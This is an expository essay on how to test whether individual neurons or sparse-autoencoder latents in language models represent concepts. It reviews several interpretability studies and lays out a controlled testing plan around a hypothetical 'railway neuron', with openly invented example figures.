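Huang and colleagues found no task in GPT-2 XL where swapping one neuron changed the answer as predicted. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports more encouraging results for small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and in one case for a single neuron.

Its first experiment looks for circuits, which are sets of units that can produce a behaviour more or less by themselves. The behaviour is subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the output was to that neuron, and kept the neurons with the highest estimates. If these neurons formed a circuit, the model would still prefer the right verb when every other neuron was set to its average activation. It would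 lose that preference when the chosen neurons were set to their averages instead.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 passed both tests almost perfectly. This is a tiny share of the model's MLP neurons, even though one neuron at two different tokens counts as two.

The second experiment uses questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and the Instruct version of the model. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons that contributed noticeably to the answer, then picked out 23 whose machine-written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them by hand into six groups:

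| Group | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| The concept of a capital | 6 |
| The concept of a state | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| "Say a capital" | 4 |
| "Say Austin" | 3 |

The researchers steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Ideally, suppressing a rail unit in the tram test would have a similar effect, and the model would still predict some kind of surface but no longer rails. However, the researchers chose one multiplier for each group, and they don't report steering random neurons for comparison.

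They then tested one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, on 50 questions about different cities. For most of the questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

So a single neuron can matter, and the earlier failure should not be generalized to all language models. Several differences could explain why the results differ. The researchers chose this neuron for its estimated effect on the answer, while Huang and colleagues chose theirs by label or by when they fired. The model is newer, and each of its neurons multiplies two sums. Huang and colleagues also required the answer to change to match another input, while steering the layer 23 neuron only stopped the model from taking the last step.

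The neuron in layer 23 seems to make the model name a capital, whichever state is involved. It doesn't carry the information that the state is Texas. Similarly, a neuron with an equally strong effect on railway text might make the model name a station, and "transport systems" would be a poor label for that role.

### When the label and the use disagree

In the same work, some neurons' descriptions don't match what the model uses them for. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that contributed mainly when the answer ended in a particular digit. One neuron contributed almost only when the sum ended in 7. Its description, from Choi and colleagues' collection, concerns years in texts about American presidents or history. The examples in the description are years such as 2017, which hint at the digit, but a reader would not guess from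 the description that the model uses the neuron for addition.

In another case, one of the neurons that influenced the choice between "have" and "has" has a negative direction whose description is about the word "G" in the context of train stations. The description of its positive direction is about words like "There" and "Here", which often come before "is" or "are" and so have a much clearer connection with verbs. A researcher who found this neuron through passages about stations might call it a railway neuron and never discover its part in grammar. The neuron's contribution was estimated, and the researchers didn't steer it by itself, but the case is a good reason to test a neuron's effects on text outside its apparent subject.

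### Neurons for "hot" in nine languages

The closest parallel to trams and transport is a task in which the researchers asked Llama for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. They looked for neurons whose estimated contribution separated either one word or a pair, such as "hot" and "cold", from the other words in every language.

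They found tens of neurons of these two kinds. One neuron contributed more on each of the nine prompts about "hot" than on any of the other 45. Another contributed more on every prompt about "hot" or "cold" than on any other prompt, so it seems to concern temperature in general. The first is like a neuron for trams, and the second is like a neuron for transport. The neurons for single words were in the early and middle layers, while those for pairs were only in the middle layers.

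This is better evidence for individual concept neurons than the experiments that copied whole vectors between translation prompts, because it identifies particular neurons. But the task used only one word per language for each concept, so the "hot" neuron could have learned a list of translations. Using "scalding" or "straight from the oven" would make the test more demanding. The researchers also don't report steering these neurons. The "hot" neuron accounted for an estimated 1.7% of the total score on its prompts, so changing it alone might not affect the answer.

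### Silencing a whole topic

In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) worked with much larger sets of neurons. He set out to show that Qwen3.8-27B keeps the topic of a text separate from the general pattern the text describes. For example, an ecosystem's collapse and a parliament's slide into gridlock can both be tipping points. He gave the model short texts, asked it to name the pattern and the topic, and set the neurons associated with one or the other to zero throughout the text and the answer.

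With its ecology neurons silenced, the model gave biophysics as the subject of a text about collapsing ecosystems. It still identified the pattern as a critical phenomenon, but explained words such as "species" and "ecologists" as analogies or corruptions of "particles" and "physicists". For a text about political gridlock, silencing the politics neurons changed the subject it gave from political science to the physics of amorphous solids. Silencing random sets with at least as many neurons in every layer changed neither answer.

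If the same worked for transport, a model with the right set silenced could still read the word "tram" but could not recognise that a text was about transport. That would be stronger evidence for a concept than a change in the probability of "stop".

The results are weak evidence so far. The paper is a single-author preprint dated November 2026, and Nordfors does not disclose how he chose the neurons, although he has released the sets so that others can repeat the tests. Each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's total. He shows a topic being silenced in only two texts, which he selected from texts written for the purpose. He acknowledges that the experiment doesn't measure how often the effect occurs.

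The two texts also make physics an easy mistake. The gridlock text compares a parliament with a pile of grains that can pour or lock into a rigid shape, and the ecosystem text is full of phrases like "critical load". A model that had become worse at reading in general might choose physics for both. Silencing a random set of neurons is a weak control for this, because those neurons may matter less to any text. Silencing the politics neurons while the model read the ecosystem text would have been more informative, but Nordfors doesn't report that comparison for topics.

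The pattern and the topic aren't fully separate either. When Nordfors silenced the tipping-point neurons, the model wrote that the ecosystem text was "Ecological Nonsense" and that its terms did not exist in real ecology. He counts this as keeping the topic because the answer still names ecology, but the model had clearly lost part of its understanding of the subject. He reports that silencing an archetype's set of neurons removes its pattern in most of the texts he tried, but leaves the topic intact less often.

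### If a set carries transport and no single neuron does

Nordfors concludes that the set of neurons separates a topic from a pattern, because most individual neurons contribute to many topics and patterns. If this is right for transport, we can't apply the set's label to the individual neurons in it.

A neuron's strongest passages can all mention trams even if the neuron doesn't stand for trams or for transport. Suppose neuron A fires on things that run on rails, including curtains, neuron B fires on journeys, including pilgrimages, and neuron C fires on city streets, including street markets. When all three fire, the text is probably about a tram. In a corpus full of tramway histories, each neuron might have trams in all its strongest passages.

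Ablating one neuron wouldn't reveal this arrangement, because without B the model could still recognise the tram from A and C. The result would look the same if the model had thirty separate transport neurons and any one of them was enough. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could silence all but one of the neurons in the set. If they are copies, each stands for transport, and the one that remains should be enough for the model to treat a tram as transport. If each carries only a part, none of them stands for transport on its own, and the remaining neuron shouldn't be enough.

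The larger a set of neurons is, the less we can infer about each neuron from a result about the whole set. Nordfors's sets average between 600 and 850 neurons in every layer, far more than the groups of sense-selective neurons in GPT-2. Sets of latents can also be large. In Hoang and colleagues' experiments on facts about cities, an automatic search for the fewest latents that carried a city's country selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000. The selected latents had to cover many cities and countries, so a set for a single country might be much smaller.

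A set can also include neurons unrelated to its subject. In the experiments on Llama, the researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every task. A search for railway neurons would probably find them too. Comparing the railway set with sets found the same way for cookery and law would show which neurons the model needs for any text.

The tram and ferry test also works for sets of neurons. A researcher could swap the values of all the candidate neurons at once, check that the model writes "water" instead of "rails", and then leave neurons out of the swap one by one until the effect disappears. The swap might still work without the neuron that first attracted attention by firing on railway passages.

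## How would one test a railway neuron from start to finish?

Swapping a tram for a ferry reveals little about a neuron if nobody knows what else makes it fire. A study of one railway neuron should therefore run its tests in a fixed order:

1. Write down the rival readings and what each one predicts.
2. Use one set of passages to choose the neuron and the activation above which it counts as firing.
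3. Run the model on a second set of passages that played no part in that choice.
4. Put the same passages through the controls.
5. Change the neuron's value while the model writes, using prompts and predictions from step 1.

The tests follow this order partly because recording takes less work than intervening. A single run over a passage is enough to record every neuron in the model, whereas each intervention needs its own run and a prompt that the model already completes sensibly. The earlier results are also needed to interpret an intervention. For example, a swap between "streetcar" and "ferry" is uninformative if the neuron activates on neither word.

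### Choosing the neuron fairly

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Some places matched by chance because the analysis tested so many of them without correcting for this.

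A search for a railway neuron can turn up neurons that pass the test by chance. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron unrelated to railways has a 1 in 1,000 chance of separating 20 rail passages from 20 others. About 37 such neurons would do so, and the best of them would look convincing. If they were tested on new passages, each would again have a 1 in 1,000 chance, so few if any would pass twice.

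The researcher should also set the threshold for firing before seeing the test passages. One option is the activation that the neuron exceeds in 1% of ordinary passages. The study should also report average activations. If it scores each passage by its highest activation, the passages need to be about equally long, because longer ones give the neuron more chances to fire.

The plan should also settle borderline cases, such as whether cable cars count as rail.

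### The test passages

The examples in this table are invented:

| Kind of passage | Example | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rail, with its usual words | "The train was full, so we stood all the way to York." | Checks that the neuron fires on new rail text at all |
| Rail, without them | "It needs a mile to stop and cannot swerve, so the driver could only sound the horn at the cow." | Separates the subject from its vocabulary |
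| Other public transport | "The last bus had gone, so they walked home." | Separates rail from public transport |
| Other transport | "The lorry broke down outside Carlisle with a load of onions." | Separates public transport from all transport |
| Misfit uses of rail words | "The bride tripped over her train." | Detects a response to the word alone |
| Rail in other languages | "Voz kasni dvadeset minuta" (Serbian for "The train is twenty minutes late") | Removes English words and their neighbours |
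| Not transport, matched for length and genre | "The brewery opened in 1863, 4 km north of the town centre, and closed in 1931." | Detects a response to the style of railway text |

With 200 passages of each kind, a firing rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Smaller sets could still distinguish a 90% rate from a 10% rate, but real neurons may show less clear-cut differences.

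It helps to build the passages in pairs that differ in one respect. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Serbian for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The two versions of a Serbian text differ only in script, while the Cyrillic version and its Russian translation differ in language but not in script. The study also measures how similar unrelated texts are when they share only such surface properties.

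The researcher should make that last comparison for a railway neuron too. If the neuron fired on the Serbian sentence about the late train, it might just respond to Serbian, so the researcher should also try Serbian sentences about cheese. This is plausible because *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of the neurons that respond to particular kinds of text fire on all text that isn't in English.

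### Why station articles are a problem

Much of the railway text in a typical corpus probably comes from encyclopaedia articles about stations, which also contain dates, distances and set phrases. A neuron could respond to any of these instead of to railways, and the twenty passages that activate it most strongly could still all come from station articles.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that could cause this confusion. One fires only in medical writing, such as research abstracts. Some respond mainly to places in Japan or Canada, and others to a token's distance from the start of the text. A neuron for articles about Japanese places would fire on Japanese stations, and a neuron for early positions would fire on the first sentence of any article. The rail passages and their controls should therefore start at the same point in their source texts.

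Comparing station articles with novels would not separate the subject from the genre, because both change at once. The researcher needs all four combinations. Here are invented average activations:

| | About rail | Not about transport |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia article | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Novel | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Station articles differ from ordinary novels in both subject and genre, and the neuron responds more strongly to them by 7.7. Changing only the genre accounts for 5.5 of that difference, and changing only the subject accounts for 2.2, so "encyclopaedia article" would be a better label for this neuron than "railways".

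The closest controls keep as much of the original text as possible. A researcher can turn an article about a station into one about a brewery by replacing the words that name the subject and keeping the dates and distances. They can pair a railway timetable with cinema listings, which also put times next to names. Texts about canals or airports would be poor controls, because a transport neuron should fire on them too.

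### Results that the neuron has to beat

Testing random neurons from the same layer shows how often an arbitrary neuron would get similar results. They should fire about as often as the railway neuron on ordinary text, because a neuron that almost never fires can't match its results. Twenty would be enough for a basic test. If the railway neuron were no different from the others, it would have a one in 21 chance of ranking first, or just under 5%, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates for tests of this type. The researcher can reuse these neurons as controls in the interventions.

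To check the search, the researcher can shuffle the labels "rail" and "not rail" among the selection passages and look for the best neuron again. Any match between that neuron's responses and the shuffled labels is due to chance.

The most thorough comparison with random units concerns latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal sparse autoencoders with versions that kept some of their random initial weights fixed, or close to their starting values, throughout training. If the usual scores measured how well an autoencoder had discovered a model's concepts, the restricted versions should have done much worse. They scored 0.87 for how well labels predicted firing, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 for changing one fact without disturbing others, compared with 0.72.

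However, the restricted latents behind those scores were less random than they sound. In the version that did best, each latent's output direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. It could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with some other, useful direction, whereas two random directions in the Gemma model tested typically have one of about 0.02. Fully frozen versions did worse, scoring between 0.57 and 0.63 on changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal autoencoders at similar settings.

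The version with frozen input weights is the closest comparison to a random neuron, because random weights determined which texts could make each latent fire. About 30% of its latents still had labels that predicted firing with more than 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. So a label that works fairly well is weak evidence that a unit has learned anything.

Korznikov and colleagues also picked the single latent that best recognised each of several concepts, such as a person's profession. At one setting, the best latents had an accuracy of 0.70 both in a dictionary with frozen output directions and in a normal one. They point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

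Random units don't always do so well. In *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026), a language model named latents that fire on descriptions of clinical trials, and a second model had to pick out the passages on which each latent fired, using only its name. Of the 11,082 named latents, 16% passed. Among the units Shen used to predict trial outcomes, the share with a usable name was about half as large for neurons or random directions as for latents. A demanding test of the label can thus separate learned latents from random directions to some extent, but this one put neurons at about the same level as random directions.

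### Could word vectors explain the result?

A model's stored token vectors already place "tram" near "train", so a neuron might do little more than measure how close a token's vector is to that of "train". To test this, the researcher can calculate every token's similarity to "train", take the highest value in each passage, and see how well it predicts the neuron's firing. If it predicts firing as well as the label "rail" does, the test gives no evidence that the neuron represents anything beyond what is already in the token vectors. The keyword-free passages matter most because none of their words should be especially close to "train".

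An untrained model provides a related control. The researcher takes a network with the same architecture but random weights, finds the neuron that best separates railway text from other text, and runs the same tests on it. That neuron can respond to a token because the token has the same vector each time, but it can't have learned anything about railways.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with sparse autoencoders for the same models with random weights. In many cases, labels for latents from the random networks predicted firing about as well as labels for latents from the trained ones. The prediction scores fell almost to chance when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. The good scores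 therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, which needs no training.

But in the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they mostly stayed tied to one token or a few, even in later layers. So an untrained network could easily produce a unit that fires on "train", but probably not one that fires on text about the driver sounding the horn at the cow.

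One version of the experiment kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything else. This would be the better control for a railway neuron, because it would show how much the similarity between the vectors for "tram" and "train" could explain without any learned processing after them.

### Would another training run produce the same neuron?

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. They ran each model on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in different models whose activations rose and fell together. With so many neurons to choose from, some will correlate by chance, so they also compared each neuron with random mixtures of another model's neurons. They counted a neuron as recurring if its highest correlation with a neuron in another model exceeded its highest correlation with a mixture by more than 0.5, on average across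 the other models.

By this standard, 4.16% of neurons recurred in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in the larger GPT-2 medium, and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. At least 95% of the neurons in each model had no counterpart, so a railway neuron without one would be typical. If the neuron didn't appear in a second run, that would limit any claim about language models in general, but it wouldn't show that the label is wrong for the model under study.

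Finding a counterpart would be more informative, though it wouldn't favour the rail reading. The recurring neurons usually had clear interpretations, but the most common type fired on a particular word or part of a word, so a neuron that detects the token "train" would be an obvious candidate to recur. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* that recurring neurons mostly persisted from one stage of training to the next, and that ablating them significantly affected the model's predictions. Both results would also fit a word detector.

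Retraining a sparse autoencoder takes much less compute than retraining the language model, which stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had 131,000 latents. Some of the unshared latents had labels that predicted their firing very well, so a good label does not guarantee that a latent will appear again when training is repeated from different starting weights.

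Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Paulo and Belrose required both the input and output weights to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the output weights.

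For latents, recurrence across dictionaries is some evidence about word form. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the machine-written labels for latents that almost never recurred and 11% of those for latents that almost always did. Removing the non-recurring latents also had much less effect on the model's predictions. A "tram" latent that appeared in only one dictionary would therefore deserve extra suspicion. But latents for single words can recur too, and non-recurring latents still tended to lie within the same region of the model's vector space, so a second dictionary might divide up the same information about trams differently.

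The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens. With one type of autoencoder, 2% of latents closely matched one in the reference dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet several standard scores were close to those of the reference dictionary much earlier. The experiment varied the amount of data and not the random start, so it doesn't measure how often latents recur between two full runs. It does support the paper's advice to check that a latent is reproducible before studying it.

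### What each reading predicts

The next table lists the results that would fit each reading perfectly, assuming the keyword-free passages also avoid words such as "platform" and "timetable".

| Test | Word form | Neighbours | Rail | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, usual words | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Rail, without them | Silent | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Other public transport | Silent | Fires on shared words, such as "stop" | Silent | Fires |
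| Other transport | Silent | Mostly silent | Silent | Fires |
| Misfit uses of "train" and "rail" | Fires | Mostly silent | Silent | Silent |
| Rail in other languages | Silent | Mostly silent | Fires | Fires |
| Encyclopaedia text, not transport | Silent | Fires on shared phrases, such as "opened in 1863" | Silent | Silent |
| Ferry's value into "The streetcar runs on" | No change | No change | "Rails" loses ground to "water" | No change |
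| Baker's value into "The ferry stopped to pick up" | No change | No change | No change | "Passengers" becomes less likely |

The first row is the same for all four readings, and a list of strongest passages usually covers only that row. The table has no row for a second training run because any of the four kinds of neuron could either recur or not recur in one.

### A mixed set of results

Suppose a researcher carries out the whole plan on one neuron in a middle layer, with 200 passages of each kind. All figures below are invented. The columns show the firing rates of the railway neuron, the highest-scoring of 20 random neurons on each row, and the best neuron from an untrained network with random word vectors.

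| Passages | Railway neuron | Highest random neuron | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, usual words | 93% | 6% | 60% |
| Rail, without them | 41% | 5% | 2% |
| Other public transport | 34% | 6% | 2% |
| Other transport | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Misfit uses of "train" and "rail" | 22% | 4% | 57% |
| Rail in German and Serbian | 58% | 7% | 1% |
| Encyclopaedia text, not transport | 12% | 6% | 2% |
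| Everyday text, not transport | 2% | 3% | 1% |

The neuron also does not fire on German or Serbian sentences about cheese. Similarity to the vector for "train" predicts its firing moderately well when the usual words are present, but hardly at all when they are absent.

No reading fits every row. The word-form reading clearly fails, because the neuron does not fire on most misfit uses but fires on many passages without railway words. The neighbour reading may explain why the figure is higher on encyclopaedia text (12%) than on everyday text (2%), but not the response to other languages. The transport reading also fits poorly, since the neuron fires on only 9% of passages about cars, lorries and other private or goods transport.

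Rail comes closest, but the neuron fires on only 41% of the keyword-free passages, far fewer than it should. Some of the passages may have been too hard for the model, so the researcher asks it what the vehicle is in each one. It names a train or tram for 140 of the 200. The neuron fires on 73 of those 140, or 52%, and on 9 of the other 60, so it misses about half of the trains that the model recognises.

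Together, a railway word and a railway subject raise the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. The rate is 2% on everyday text. A railway word in a non-railway setting raises it by 20 points, and text about a railway without the usual words raises it by 39. Adding both would give 61%, but the rate when both are present is 93%. This could happen even if the neuron doesn't respond specifically to the combination. If the word and the subject each push the activation part of the way to the threshold, the two together will often cross it when neither would alone.

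The neuron's scope is less clear. It fires on 50 of 100 passages about buses but only 18 of 100 about ferries. It also fires on 7 of the 20 keyword-free passages about freight trains, where a random neuron would probably fire on one at most. "Public transport" would explain the response to buses but not the response to freight trains.

Setting the neuron to its ferry value in 50 streetcar prompts makes "rails" less likely relative to "water" in 38 of them. For the random neurons, this happens in 18 to 32 prompts. The average change is small, which suggests that the model gets most of its information about rails from elsewhere. Setting the neuron to its baker value in 50 ferry prompts makes "passengers" less likely in 27, about as many as expected by chance. A second training run contains no matching neuron, so the conclusion applies only to this model.

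Given these results, the researcher should reject "transport systems" and describe the neuron as one that responds to text about rail, most reliably when it contains a railway word, and sometimes to text about buses. The researcher could reasonably be about 95% confident that the neuron responds to more than particular words, because three kinds of passage support this and the controls don't reproduce the effect. They should be much less confident, perhaps 60%, that buses belong in the description.

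The doubt about buses comes from the wording of the passages. Sixty of the bus passages contain "stop", "fare" or "timetable", and the neuron fires on 39 of them. It fires on only 11 of the 40 that contain none of these words. Words like these may therefore account for much of the response. However, the researcher thought of this split after seeing the results, and 11 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 43%. To settle the question, the researcher would need to write down a prediction and then test it on new bus passages without those words.
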